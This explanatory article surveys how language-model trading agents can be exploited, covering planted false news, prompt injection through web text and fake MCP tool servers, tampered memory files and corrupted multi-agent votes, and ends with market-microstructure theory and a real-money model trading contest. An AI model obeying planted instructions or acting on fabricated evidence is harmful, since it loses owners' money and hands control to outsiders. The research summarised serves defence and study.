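# Exploiting language-model trading agents: adversarial counterparties and planted information

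## How a language-model trader works and where outsiders can reach it

A language-model trading agent is a program in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) reads market information and decides which orders to place, without a person approving each one. Computers have traded on fixed numerical rules for decades. These newer agents also read ordinary prose, such as news reports and social media posts, and their owners hope this gives them an edge, meaning an average profit before trading costs and losses to better-informed or hostile traders. Other people can take that profit by predicting what an agent will do and trading accordingly, or by planting text, orders or instructions that change what it does. People disagree about whether the edge outweighs these losses, and much of the disagreement depends on fairly mundane details of how the agents work.

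### One decision

The simplest design needs very little code. To study attacks on such an agent, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built one in 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each trading day, the program sends the model a market snapshot and a block of text from news and social media, sometimes with analysts' comments. The snapshot holds the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the trading volume, and some technical indicators, which are summaries of past prices. One is the relative strength index, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when recent gains outweigh recent losses. The program also sends what the agent already owns and how much cash it has left. The model also gets a standing instruction, the prompt, to follow trends and hold one position at a time.

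The model's answer has a fixed form, which Wang and Saxena write more or less like this:

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

Here π is the agent, m the market snapshot and x the text. The agent returns an action a (buy, sell or hold), a quantity q, a price tp at which to take the profit, and a stop-loss price sl, at which an automatic sale caps the loss. Say the agent has $20,000 to spend, and shares in a fictional company, Harbour Foods, have been climbing towards $50 on mildly good news. The model decides to buy 300 shares, take the profit at $53 and stop the loss at $48.50. In a live agent, ordinary software turns those values into orders and sends them to a broker. The loop runs again at the next decision, with the new position among the inputs.

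Wang and Saxena defend this minimal design as faster and cheaper. More elaborate agents can take minutes to make each decision, too long to profit from a piece of news. That seems right for trading on headlines but less so for slower strategies. Retail customers can also now choose much stronger models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration at the American retail broker Robinhood in which the customer chose from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

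Many published designs split the work among several models. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 academic designs, which usually have analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents process market data together. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) distinguish adaptive agents from procedural ones. In an adaptive agent, the model chooses which tools to use and when. A tool is any outside function, such as a price lookup, a search of recent posts or an order form. A procedural agent runs through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. The difference matters to an outsider because an adaptive agent may read pages that its owner never considered.

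### What happens to the order

An exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders by price. Just before the agent's order arrives, the book for Harbour Foods might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.10 | 400 |
| Sell | $50.05 | 200 |
| Sell | $50.02 | 100 |
| Buy | $49.98 | 150 |
| Buy | $49.95 | 300 |

These are all limit orders. Each one sets the worst price its owner will accept and waits for a match. The gap between the best selling price and the best buying price, 4 cents here, is the spread. Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and profit from the spread. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $49.98 and sells them at $50.02 earns $4. It risks losing money when its counterparty (whoever takes the other side of a trade) knows something that the price does not yet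 reflect. Traders call this kind of loss adverse selection.

The agent sends a market order, which buys at once at whatever prices are on offer. It gets 100 shares at $50.02 and 200 at $50.05, for $15,012 in all. The cheapest remaining offer is now $50.10, so the order has pushed the best selling price up by 8 cents, which is its price impact. If the agent immediately sold everything back, it would receive $14,989.50 and lose $22.50, even with no news and no cheating. A limit order to buy at $50.00 would have cost less, but the agent might never have found a seller at that price.

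Small losses like these recur with every trade. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines a strategy's net return as the return on its holdings minus fees, spread, price impact, delay, financing, and costs specific to the trading venue. An agent that trades more often therefore needs a larger edge to break even.

Short selling is a way to profit from a falling price. A trader who expects a fall borrows 100 shares, sells them at $49.98 and collects $4,998. If the price drops to $47, the trader buys 100 shares back for $4,700, returns them to the lender and keeps $298, less a borrowing fee. If the price rises to $53, the trader loses $302 plus the fee. Wang and Saxena point out in their attack study that a person who can make other traders sell could profit from it by short selling.

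According to Zhu and Cai, crypto markets never close, and trading is split among many separate venues. In on-chain markets, programs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) carry out the trades, and anyone can inspect the record.

### Where outsiders can reach the loop

Posting text is the cheapest way for an outsider to reach a trading agent. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* has only a public account on a platform such as X, with no money, no broker and no knowledge of the agent's prompt or model. If the agent's news software picks up a post from that account, the attacker's words reach the model. Some commercial data feeds also draw on public posts. Robinhood (2026) lists an $8-a-month add-on for its customers' agents that tracks social chatter across thousands of American stocks, though a feed like that may pass along only a summary or a score. Builders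 copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, so one post can reach many agents at once. Wang and Saxena surveyed 15 designs and found none whose paper describes both tracing a news item to its origin and checking it against other sources.

Anyone with money can reach the agent through prices and orders. The $15,012 purchase above moved the best selling price of Harbour Foods by 8 cents, and a run of such trades would move the indicators that the agent computes from past prices. The same sum would have no visible effect on a heavily traded stock but may greatly affect the price of an obscure token. A trader can also place orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand, a practice called spoofing. Spoofing directly misleads only an agent that receives order book data. Wang and Saxena's reference agent receives prices, volume and indicators instead,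 so a false order would have to shift one of those first.

The owner instructs the model through a prompt, but the model receives that prompt and the day's news as one continuous text, and language models don't always distinguish the two. The model may therefore treat a sentence an outsider wrote in the news as a command.

Outsiders can also attack an agent's stored memory and tools, which lie deeper inside the system. An agent that trades over weeks keeps its positions and past trades in a file and reads them back before each decision. In their experiments, Yan and colleagues tampered with such files and also replaced the server that supplied prices and social posts with a fake one. Agents commonly reach such servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling tools that third parties publish. Altering an agent's files normally requires breaking into the owner's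 system, but an attacker who publishes a malicious tool may not need to, because the owner might connect it voluntarily to get the advertised data.

The agent's trades can also expose it to outsiders who use no deception. Wang and Saxena ran their reference agent 150 times on unaltered inputs, with a little randomness switched on, and it made the original decision every time. A live agent will be harder to predict because its inputs change constantly, but someone who runs the same public model on the same public news could make a decent guess at its order before it arrives. In on-chain markets, others can reorder transactions before they take effect, and Zhu and Cai note that a trader with a correct signal can lose the whole gain to ordering and fees. Trades also affect the prices that other agents read, so the survey of 15 designs treats trades by compromised agents as a separate threat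 from attacks on information sources and attacks on the agents themselves.

### Information injection and prompt injection

Planted text can work in two ways. The first, information injection, means planting false evidence that an agent acts on within its own rules. For example, somebody might falsely claim on a forum that Harbour Foods has won a regional prize for its marmalade. An agent whose owner told it to weigh company news would be following its instructions if it read the post, counted it as mildly good news and bought ten shares.

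Prompt injection means planting text that an agent treats as an instruction instead of as data. For example, a recipe page about the same marmalade contains nothing false, but it includes a line asking any AI program that reads it to end its next report with the word "breakfast". The agent follows this stranger's instruction and ends its next report to its owner with "breakfast".

Wang and Saxena describe the difference as one between the data plane, the information the agent exists to act on, and the control plane, which covers its prompt, role and use of tools. A filter can look for a command in a news feed because commands don't belong there, but a fabricated report of an event can have the same form as a genuine one. Wang and Saxena conclude that no defender can tell genuine and fabricated reports apart from their content alone. The defender needs either provenance, meaning verifiable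 evidence of where the item came from, or the agent's own market state. This conclusion is hard to dispute for a single short post in its first minute, but it is weaker an hour later, when other outlets have either confirmed the story or not reported it.

The two kinds of attack also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Wang and Saxena class five techniques as information injection, but one of them presents a few selected indicators and tells the agent to base its decision on those alone, which would ordinarily be read as partly an instruction. Any comparison of how well the two kinds of attack work therefore depends somewhat on how the researchers classified such cases.

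### Who runs such agents in late 2026

The best figures come from Robinhood. In May 2026 it let technically minded customers connect outside agents to their accounts through MCP, and it says more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by 29 September. That is about one in 200 of the roughly 29 million customers Roberts reports. Robinhood also says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts describes this as agents "transacting", but a tool use can be just a price check, so the figure is weak evidence of how many orders the agents place.

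Agentic accounts hold little money so far. On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said they held over $250 million of customers' assets, compared with nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to a Chinese transcript (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). That averages roughly $1,700 across 150,000 accounts, or less if the number of accounts grew in October. The accounts start empty, and an agent can use only the money its owner has moved in.

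Some of these accounts may not contain a trading agent in the strict sense, because a person may still approve each order. At the end of September Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which need no technical setup, and Tenev described them on the October call as working but at an early stage. By default, the customer must approve each trade these agents make, but can switch that requirement off. PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) also describes unsupervised trading as an option the customer has to choose. The company's figures do not show how many people have chosen it. Robinhood has also announced Loops, a feature that lets an agent repeat a strategy around the clock, including while its owner sleeps, which would be impractical if the owner had to approve every trade.

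Other brokers differ in how much they let a model do. Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* contrasts IG Australia, where a connected model could view positions but not place orders, with Interactive Brokers, where the model drafted orders and the client approved them. The standard connection at Interactive Brokers still works that way, and the firm's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* promises that instructions never become orders automatically. But Interactive Brokers now also advertises "Autonomous Trading" in *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. This second product executes supported trades on criteria the client sets, inside an isolated part of the account. Roberts reports that Public.com, eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

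An agent that controls a crypto wallet does not need a broker. Anyone who has a wallet's private key can move the money in it, so a program with the key can trade directly on-chain, with no firm in between to cap the amount or ask for confirmation.

Anyone can download an open-source design. Yan and colleagues list TradingAgents, AI-Trader, NoFX and ValueCell among those available. The most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, by Wang and Saxena's count, though stars are a poor measure of how much money is at risk. Seven of the 15 designs in their survey have public code, but none of the seven includes the part that sends orders to a market, so users who want to trade have to add it themselves.

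## Three views on whether these agents are prey

People who disagree about trading agents can still agree on how to add up the result. Over a year, an owner ends up with:

net result = edge − fees and model costs − adverse selection − losses on trades induced by false information − theft

Fees here mean all ordinary trading costs, including the spread and price impact. Model costs are what the owner pays for the language model and its data. Adverse selection includes losses to traders who merely guessed the agent's next order. The entry for false information covers only trades the agent would not have made without planted evidence, and theft is money taken out of the account. Zhu and Cai's formula for net return breaks down ordinary costs in more detail but has no separate entry for deception or theft.

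A $10,000 account with a 5% yearly edge earns $500 in an average year. If the owner also has a 5% chance each year of losing the whole account, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, which cancels the edge before fees. Over ten years, the chance of never losing the account is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Roughly six owners in ten would finish with $16,300 and an excellent track record, and the other four would have nothing.

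Smaller losses can have the same effect. Suppose the agent puts $8,000 into a stock because of a false story and loses 2%, or $160, when the story collapses. Three such trades a year would use up most of the $500. An owner can also lose the edge without an attacker. Robinhood sells a feed of social chatter for $8 a month, or $96 a year, which is about a fifth of the edge on a $10,000 account. On $1,700, roughly the average agentic account at Robinhood this autumn, a 5% edge earns $85 a year, which is less than the feed costs.

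The 5% figure may be too high. Zhu and Cai reviewed public research through August 2026 and found no evidence that any general AI design earns lasting profits after costs across different market conditions. They add that private firms may have better results than they publish. An agent with no edge loses money to fees whether or not anybody attacks it, so the dispute over predators matters only for agents that have an edge.

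### The agents are prey

Wang and Saxena make most of this case in their attack study. A forger only has to write something that fits the agent's rules. The agents mostly ignored a story about a different company, but they did not check whether a story was true. They responded to signs of credibility, such as a named source or an urgent tone, which honest breaking news also has.

The owner can't easily remove this weakness, because it comes from what makes the agent useful. When a report appears that a chief executive has been arrested, a person might hesitate, look for a second report, or be asleep. Wang and Saxena point out that delegation removes all of these accidental safeguards.

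They also argue that disagreement among people limits the damage a rumour can do, because some believe it and sell while others doubt it and buy from them. Agents that run the same few models on the same feeds are more likely to sell together, with fewer buyers on the other side. This also changes what manipulation costs. In a pump-and-dump scheme, a manipulator buys a stock, promotes it to raise the price, and then sells. Wang and Saxena argue that the cost grows with the trading volume the manipulator has to generate. With agents, the victims supply that volume, and the post costs almost nothing regardless of how many agents read it.

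Having several models check one another does not guarantee protection. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, compared four ways of connecting agents and concluded that "no architecture is inherently robust". Suppose three analyst agents vote, and an attacker has corrupted what one of them reads so that it votes to buy. The other two can outvote it if both want to hold, but if one already leans towards buying, the corrupted vote completes a majority. If a risk manager agent has the last word, anyone who controls its instructions can overrule all the others, though that takes more access than posting on a forum. Zhu and Cai also worry, more generally, that agents built on the same base model may agree at great length without providing independent evidence.

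These results show that the agents are easy to mislead, but not that they lose more than they earn. Neither Wang and Saxena nor Na and colleagues claim that they do, and Wang and Saxena stress that the attacker chooses the trade while the market determines whether the victim gains or loses on it. The claim that the agents are prey is thus partly a reconstruction, which combines the cheap attack and the many victims from these papers with a prediction that profit-seeking people will keep attacking until the edge is gone. The prediction is reasonable, but it concerns the attackers' incentives, and experiments on misled agents provide little evidence about those.

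### The weakness is ordinary engineering

Wang and Saxena also supply much of the case for optimism. They surveyed 15 academic designs and found no paper that describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. None of the seven designs with public code enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. One can read these gaps as proof that the agents are defenceless or, equally, as a list of mostly routine work that nobody has done yet. Market rules already require controls of this kind, and in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, automatic halts and hard loss limits removed the crashes that the agents otherwise caused or deepened.

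A hard limit works even when no one knows whether a story is true. If ordinary software capped any purchase based on one unconfirmed report at 5% of the account, the $8,000 purchase in the example above would shrink to $500, and a 2% fall would cost $10 instead of $160. Wang and Saxena propose a similar cap. They also propose that the agent size each order according to its confidence in the claim behind it, so that a dramatic story from a poor source leads to a smaller trade. They expect owners to adopt these two measures first, since the others need more time or infrastructure that doesn't exist yet.

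Wang and Saxena found that the owner's settings affected an agent's security more than the choice of model did, and they use this to argue against the idea that such agents are inherently unsafe. Telling the agent to trade cautiously protected it when it had no plan to trade, but not when it was about to buy anyway.

More evidence comes from Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, who studied systems in which one agent reads social media, another reads news and a third reads company accounts. A coordinator then merges their reports into a decision. The attacker can post only on social media, and in the harmful version of the attack posts nothing but bad news. The researchers tried two ways of rebuilding the coordinator:

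- One coordinator looks only for reasons to buy and another only for reasons to sell, and a third weighs the two reports. A flood of gloomy posts then can't crowd out the favourable evidence, because somebody has the job of presenting it.
- Three coordinators read the same reports with partly overlapping briefs. A final one gives more weight to views that agree in pairs and less to outliers.

Both designs weakened the effect of the posts on the final decision. Sua and colleagues conclude that extra structure can make such a system more robust instead of spreading the damage. They also write that these systems are not inherently robust, which is nearly word for word what Na and colleagues found. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Na and colleagues conclude that security has to come from deliberate validation and aggregation, not from the number of agents, and Sua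 and colleagues built two examples of such aggregation.

It is hard to say how far those examples carry over, because the main experiments covered one stock in one month and the attacker followed a fixed script. A coordinator that relies on news and accounts to correct social media would probably do worse against an attacker who had also planted news stories. People who hold this view are also more confident than the researchers whose work supports it. None of those researchers describes the problem as ordinary or nearly solved, and Wang and Saxena measured only one of the five directions for defence they list in their attack study.

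Its main difficulty is that a defence can take away the trading advantage it protects. Wang and Saxena note that news loses its trading value while the agent waits for a second source. The 5% cap also applies to true stories, where a $500 purchase earns one sixteenth of what an $8,000 purchase would have. Owners who hoped to profit from headlines within seconds will probably notice these losses, though owners of slow strategies may hardly notice them.

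### Exploitation is possible but seldom pays

This view is almost entirely reconstructed, because its best arguments come from researchers who were warning about attacks. An attacker profits from misleading an agent only by taking a position before the agent trades or by taking the other side of its order. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's study has only a social media account and so earns nothing. They write that market noise swamps the effect of a single forced trade, and that profiting from such trades takes capital, a broker and speed. They leave open how many agents would have to read the same post to make the attack worthwhile.

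Suppose an attacker sells short 1,000 shares of Harbour Foods at $50, then makes a false public statement that misleads trading agents into pushing the price down by 1%. The attacker earns $500 before costs. But the price could easily move 2% that day for unrelated reasons, which would make or lose the attacker $1,000. The attacker has also taken on a $50,000 position, and an investigator could connect the false statement to the brokerage record of the short sale.

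The victim may not lose much either. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines on a single day in simulations that each ran for more than a year. A language model scored the headlines and a fixed rule combined the scores with a price forecast, so the system was not quite a trading agent in the sense used here. The alterations usually reduced its earnings, but it stayed profitable, and some of them raised its return. An owner might reasonably call that a nuisance, but Rizvani and colleagues conclude that an owner who still sees a profit will never notice the attack. Both readings fit the result. Which one matters more depends on how often attacks happen, and these simulations can't show that because each included only one day of attack.

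Na and colleagues found that the share of decisions an attack changes is a poor guide to the money lost. This points to the same conclusion, although they present it as a warning against ranking attacks by success rate. One reason for the mismatch is that their simulated portfolio could not sell short, so when an agent that owned no shares switched from "hold" to "sell", its account stayed the same.

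There are three replies, and they are not equally strong:

- Noise protects the victim of one attack much better than the victim of a hundred. Wang and Saxena argue that a sustained campaign produces a steady stream of orders whose direction the attacker knows. If each attack is worth $500 on average, chance gains and losses would mostly cancel over many attempts while the $500s added up. Each further post also gives investigators more to work with, so it isn't obvious that a long campaign beats a short one.
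- Some markets are so thin that the attacker hardly has to worry about noise. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines agents that trade options, contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset. Certain options find few buyers or sellers. The paper describes an attacker who first induces the agent's order and then fills it, so that whatever the agent overpays goes more or less directly to the attacker. Some options positions can also lose more than the trader put in, in which case the whole account is no longer the worst possible loss.
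- Theft needs no favourable price at all. Na and colleagues cite a case in which an outsider's input steered a deployed agent into sending the outsider its funds.

The claim that exploitation is rarely profitable therefore seems most convincing for heavily traded shares in ordinary brokerage accounts. It seems weak for obscure options and tokens, and it hardly applies to an agent that can send money out of its own wallet.

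### Where the views part

The disagreement is about five questions, and a reasonable person could answer them differently for Apple shares than for an obscure token.

1. How much does it cost to be predictable? Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports on research by the finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou into how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These are investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, which is roughly what Wang and Saxena's trend-following agent does. Traders can exploit that habit without publishing a single false word. If this cost turns out to be large, better checks on the news will not rescue the agents.

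2. How far does false evidence steer decisions? Researchers don't measure this in the same way. Wang and Saxena generally count an attack as successful if the agent's action or quantity changes at all. Na and colleagues count only cases in which the decision changes to the one the attacker wanted. Neither figure can go into the accounts until somebody converts it into dollars.

3. Can attackers collect? This depends on how many agents share a feed, how thinly the asset trades, and whether the attacker can take the other side of the order. Small accounts help the owners here, since a few hundred agents with $1,700 each can't move a large stock very far.

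4. Does the law deter them? A penalty should worry a person who trades through a broker under their own name more than it worries the holder of an anonymous wallet. Enforcement may also be harder than in older schemes. Wang and Saxena point out that misled agents place real orders of their own, which makes the resulting volume harder to flag as manipulation than volume that a manipulator has faked.

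5. Do the defences leave an edge? Wang and Saxena want researchers to report how many attacks still succeed at a fixed false-positive rate, the share of genuine items or normal decisions that the defence wrongly blocks. Without the second number the first means little, since an agent that ignored all news would resist every false headline and would also have no reason to pay for a news feed.

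## What predictability costs a trader when nobody lies to it

A trading agent can steadily lose money to people who never deceive it. Some of them have better information about the asset than the agent has, and others know what the agent is about to do. Economists analyzed both cases decades before language models existed. The two are easy to confuse but have different remedies. Being predictable also sometimes makes trading cheaper.

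### Trading with people who know more

The financial analyst Jack Treynor described the basic mechanism in 1971 under the pen name Walter Bagehot. Richard Roll explains in the American Finance Association's *Jack Treynor, Modest Genius* (2017) that market makers set their spread to recover what they lose to adverse selection, and that people who trade for ordinary reasons, such as needing cash, pay it. *The Only Game in Town Trader Description* (Brigida, 2022) adds a third group from Treynor's article, traders who think they have special information but don't. Market makers profit from them too. An agent that buys on a headline the price already reflects belongs in this group, even if it understood the headline well.

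Such an agent can't count on breaking even, because the market maker has to impose a spread to survive. For this reason, Treynor (1995, reprint), in *The Only Game in Town*, rejects the argument that random trades win as often as they lose, so trades based on any information should do a little better. The person on the other side also had a reason to trade at that moment, and Treynor (1981), in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?*, argues that this reason can cost a trader far more than the commission. He notes that traders tend to picture that person as a random investor.

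Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, turned the argument into a model. Their market maker has no running costs and faces enough competition that it earns nothing on average. Anonymous traders arrive one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one share or leave. The market maker sets its selling price (the ask) at the share's expected value given that the next trader wants to buy, and its buying price (the bid) at the expected value given that the next trader wants to sell.

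Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $110 or $90, with equal chance. One trader in five already knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random.

- If the share is worth $110, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the rest, so 60% of arrivals are buyers.
- If it is worth $90, the informed traders all sell, and only 40% of arrivals are buyers.
- A purchase therefore raises the chance of $110 from 50% to 60%, and the ask is 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. By the same reasoning the bid is $98.

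An uninformed trader pays $102 for something worth $100 on average, or sells it for $98. Either way, the trader loses $2 on average, even though nobody in this market has lied or made a mistake. An informed trader gains $8. The market maker collects $2 from each of four traders in five and pays $8 to the fifth, so it breaks even.

With the same numbers, a trader who picks the right value with probability q gains 90 + 20q − 102 dollars on average from a purchase, which is positive only if q is above 60%. So a language model that reads the news and is right 55% of the time would lose money, although it beats a coin toss. After one purchase the market maker raises the quotes to $100 and $103.85, and the next buyer has to be right more than 69% of the time. Glosten and Milgrom show that spreads widen when insiders become more numerous or better informed. If there are so many insiders that uninformed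 traders won't accept the spread, trading can stop.

In real markets the spread also covers the market maker's costs and profit, so only part of it reflects adverse selection, but the agent pays all of it. Harbour Foods, the fictional company from the earlier examples, had a bid of $49.98 and an ask of $50.02. An agent that buys the stock with its whole account and sells it again once a week loses 0.08% each time, or about 4.2% a year, which would take up most of a 5% edge. For a $200 share with a one-cent spread, the same trading costs about 0.26% a year.

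### Who pays for whom

Glosten and Milgrom's traders can only buy or sell one share at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, let them choose how much to trade, which is why his model has become the usual way to think about price impact. One insider knows the asset's true value v. Other people, called noise traders, buy and sell random amounts that add up to u. The insider orders x shares, and the market makers see only the total, x + u. They set the price at:

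p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, and λ (lambda) is how much each share ordered moves the price. Kyle shows that λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ), where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the asset's value, a measure of how much the insider might know, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order. An order of a given size therefore moves the price more when the insider might know more, and less when more variable noise trading hides the insider's order.

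Suppose the value of a share typically differs from p₀ by $2, and the noise traders' orders typically add up to net purchases or sales of 10,000 shares. Then λ is $0.0001, so an order for 100 shares moves the price by one cent. An insider who knows the share is worth $3 more than its price buys 15,000 shares. The purchase raises the price by $1.50 on average, and the insider keeps the other $1.50 a share, or $22,500 in total.

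The insider's profit, averaged over everything the insider might learn, is σᵥσᵤ / 2, or $10,000 a round. The noise traders' average loss is λσᵤ², also $10,000. The two are equal because the market makers break even, so all of the insider's profit comes from the noise traders. If the noise traders double the amounts they trade, the insider also doubles the order and makes twice as much, and prices are no more volatile than before. Many new agents trading on little information could therefore make better-informed traders richer without making prices more volatile.

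Such a market can't become so efficient that nobody could exploit anyone, as Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) explain in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything, no one could earn that money back, so no one would do the research, and prices would stop reflecting what it finds. In their model, people become informed until the advantage just covers the cost. More traders become informed when there is more noise. Cheaper information makes prices more accurate and reduces the advantage of having it.

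This last result is awkward for the owner of a news-reading agent. Language models make company announcements very cheap for everybody to read, so the gain from reading them should shrink towards the cost of running the model. Zhu and Cai cite work that fits this pattern. It found that hedge funds that advertised their use of AI did relatively well at first, then lost their lead as the technology spread.

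The best-known measurement of what ordinary people lose in this way comes from Taiwan. Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean used the complete trading records of its stock market for 1995 to 1999 to estimate that trading cost individual investors, as a group, 3.8 percentage points of return a year. Roughly two-thirds of this went on commissions and transaction taxes, so at most about a third was lost to better-informed traders. Nearly all of what individuals lost to other traders came from their aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once. An agent that sends market orders trades in the same way, but it would avoid most of the cost if it traded rarely in a country with low commissions and no transaction tax.

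### When others know the order is coming

All of these losses can occur without anyone predicting the victim. In Kyle's model, noise traders are unpredictable by construction, and they lose because the market makers can't tell their orders from the insider's. If the market makers could recognise an order as uninformed, they would have no reason to change the price and would fill it at p₀, so the trader would lose nothing.

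A well-informed trader can also be easy to predict. An agent might correctly conclude that a takeover bid makes a company worth more, and still earn nothing because faster programs reached the same conclusion and bought first. So the cost of predictability depends on who can predict the trader's order and what they can do before it arrives.

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) analyses the worst case, in which a large trader has to sell and its rivals know it. In the model, the rivals first sell alongside the victim, which drives the price down further, and then buy back near the bottom. Most of their gain comes from the price impact of the victim's order, not their own.

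In a simplified example, a token trades at $10, and every 1,000 tokens sold lower the price by 5 cents. An agent has to sell 10,000 tokens. Left alone, it would push the price down to $9.50 and receive $9.75 per token on average. Now suppose another trader first sells 4,000 borrowed tokens at an average of $9.90. The agent then sells from $9.80 down to $9.30 and receives $9.55 on average. The other trader buys back 4,000 tokens at an average of $9.40, which raises the price to $9.50. That trader makes $2,000, and the agent receives $2,000 less than it would have if left alone. The temporary drop to $9.30 could also force other owners to sell.

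Brunnermeier and Pedersen list stop-loss orders among the rules that can reveal what a trader will do. Their most famous example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 while its counterparties allegedly sold assets they expected it to be forced to sell. Wang and Saxena want ordinary software to enforce stop-losses so that the model can't overrule them. This is sensible protection against a misled model, but a sale that must happen at a certain price is also the kind a predator would most like to know about. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping the level secret, and perhaps by avoiding the round numbers and standard percentages that other people's agents are likely to choose.

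Predatory trading is profitable only if the market is illiquid and the victim's position is large compared with what other traders can buy. A $1,700 account, about the average size of an agentic account at Robinhood, is too small to meet the second condition in almost any listed stock. Thousands of such accounts with the same stop-loss might together meet it in a small company's stock.

But predictable traders often get better prices. Some large investors announce their orders in advance, a practice known as sunshine trading. Other people learn from the announcement that the order isn't based on secret information, and potential buyers and sellers have time to gather. In theory this usually lowers the announcer's trading costs, though its effect on everyone else is unclear.

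The closest thing to a direct test comes from the oil market, where a large exchange-traded fund regularly had to sell its expiring crude oil futures and buy later ones. Everyone could predict these "roll" trades. In *Liquidity, resiliency and market quality around predictable trades*, Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016) examined records of individual trading accounts and found no evidence that traders systematically preyed on the fund. On the roll dates, spreads were narrower, the order book was deeper and more accounts than usual supplied liquidity. They conclude that when a market is resilient, meaning that prices recover quickly after a large order, traders supply liquidity to a predictable customer instead of exploiting it.

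In an earlier version of the study, Bessembinder and colleagues estimated that the rolls still cost the fund an average of 3% a year, which they attributed to the sheer volume of trading. A fund can evidently lose a good deal on predictable trades even when no other trader preys on it.

Many American retail brokers send their customers' orders to wholesale trading firms, which often fill them at slightly better prices than the public quotes because small investors' orders seldom carry much information. Owners of trading agents currently benefit from this reputation for uninformed trading. They might lose it if their agents learned to buy a second before prices rose, since the wholesalers would then suffer adverse selection.

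The whole market knew about the oil fund's trades, so many firms competed to take the other side. An agent's next order may be known only to the few people who run the same model on the same inputs. This difference seems important because Brunnermeier and Pedersen find that predation is fiercest when there are few predators. An agent that broadcast its intentions might therefore be safer than one whose intentions only a few people had worked out.

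### Six models with published positions

In October 2025 the company Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest that came close to such a broadcast. It gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where outsiders can check every trade. The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that track a coin's price, never expire and let a trader take a position several times larger than the deposit. They could choose among six well-known coins and saw only numerical data, no news. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model made a decision every two to three minutes and had to state a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition that would cancel the plan. Nof1 included these plans in the next prompt and published the prompts on its website.

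In one of Nof1's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, with a stop at $106,361 and a target of $111,000. It reconsidered the trade 443 times over nearly 16 hours and kept to its plan every time until the price reached the target. Anyone who had read the plan would have known where Claude intended to sell.

The models also had habits that an attentive rival could have learned from their trades alone:

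- Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often bet on falling prices, and Claude rarely did.
- Qwen3-Max took the largest positions, reported the most confidence and set its stops and targets closest to the purchase price. GPT-5 reported the least confidence. How confident a model claimed to be had no apparent connection with how well it traded.
- Gemini traded most often, and in trial runs it was more likely than the others to abandon its exit plan early.
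- Claude and Qwen usually held one or two positions at a time, while some others held nearly all six.

Nof1 also found that small changes to the prompt altered the models' behaviour, and that rankings changed from one run to the next. These habits therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. An outsider who knew only that a private agent used Gemini would know much less about its habits than one who also knew its prompt.

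The season ended on 3 November. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* give the same results for the two winners but different results for the four losers. ForkLog took its figures from Nof1's founder and noted that the contest's own website showed worse figures.

| Model | Final balance, from Protos | Final balance, from ForkLog |
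|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |
| All six | $43,171 | $42,298 |

On either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their $60,000 in just over two weeks. Fees explain part of the loss. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, a little under a quarter of the loss Protos reports for it. Qwen finished first despite paying more in fees, $1,654.

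The contest provides little evidence of skill. Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money by 27 October, and the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) describes a simulation to test whether chance could explain such gains. A program that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency, did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. If each of six such programs had an independent 10% chance, at least one would do so in 47% of contests. The test soon became unnecessary because the market turned and most of the models lost money. Nof1 had warned that the season was too short to show which model traded best, and it promised better statistics and more varied prompts in later seasons.

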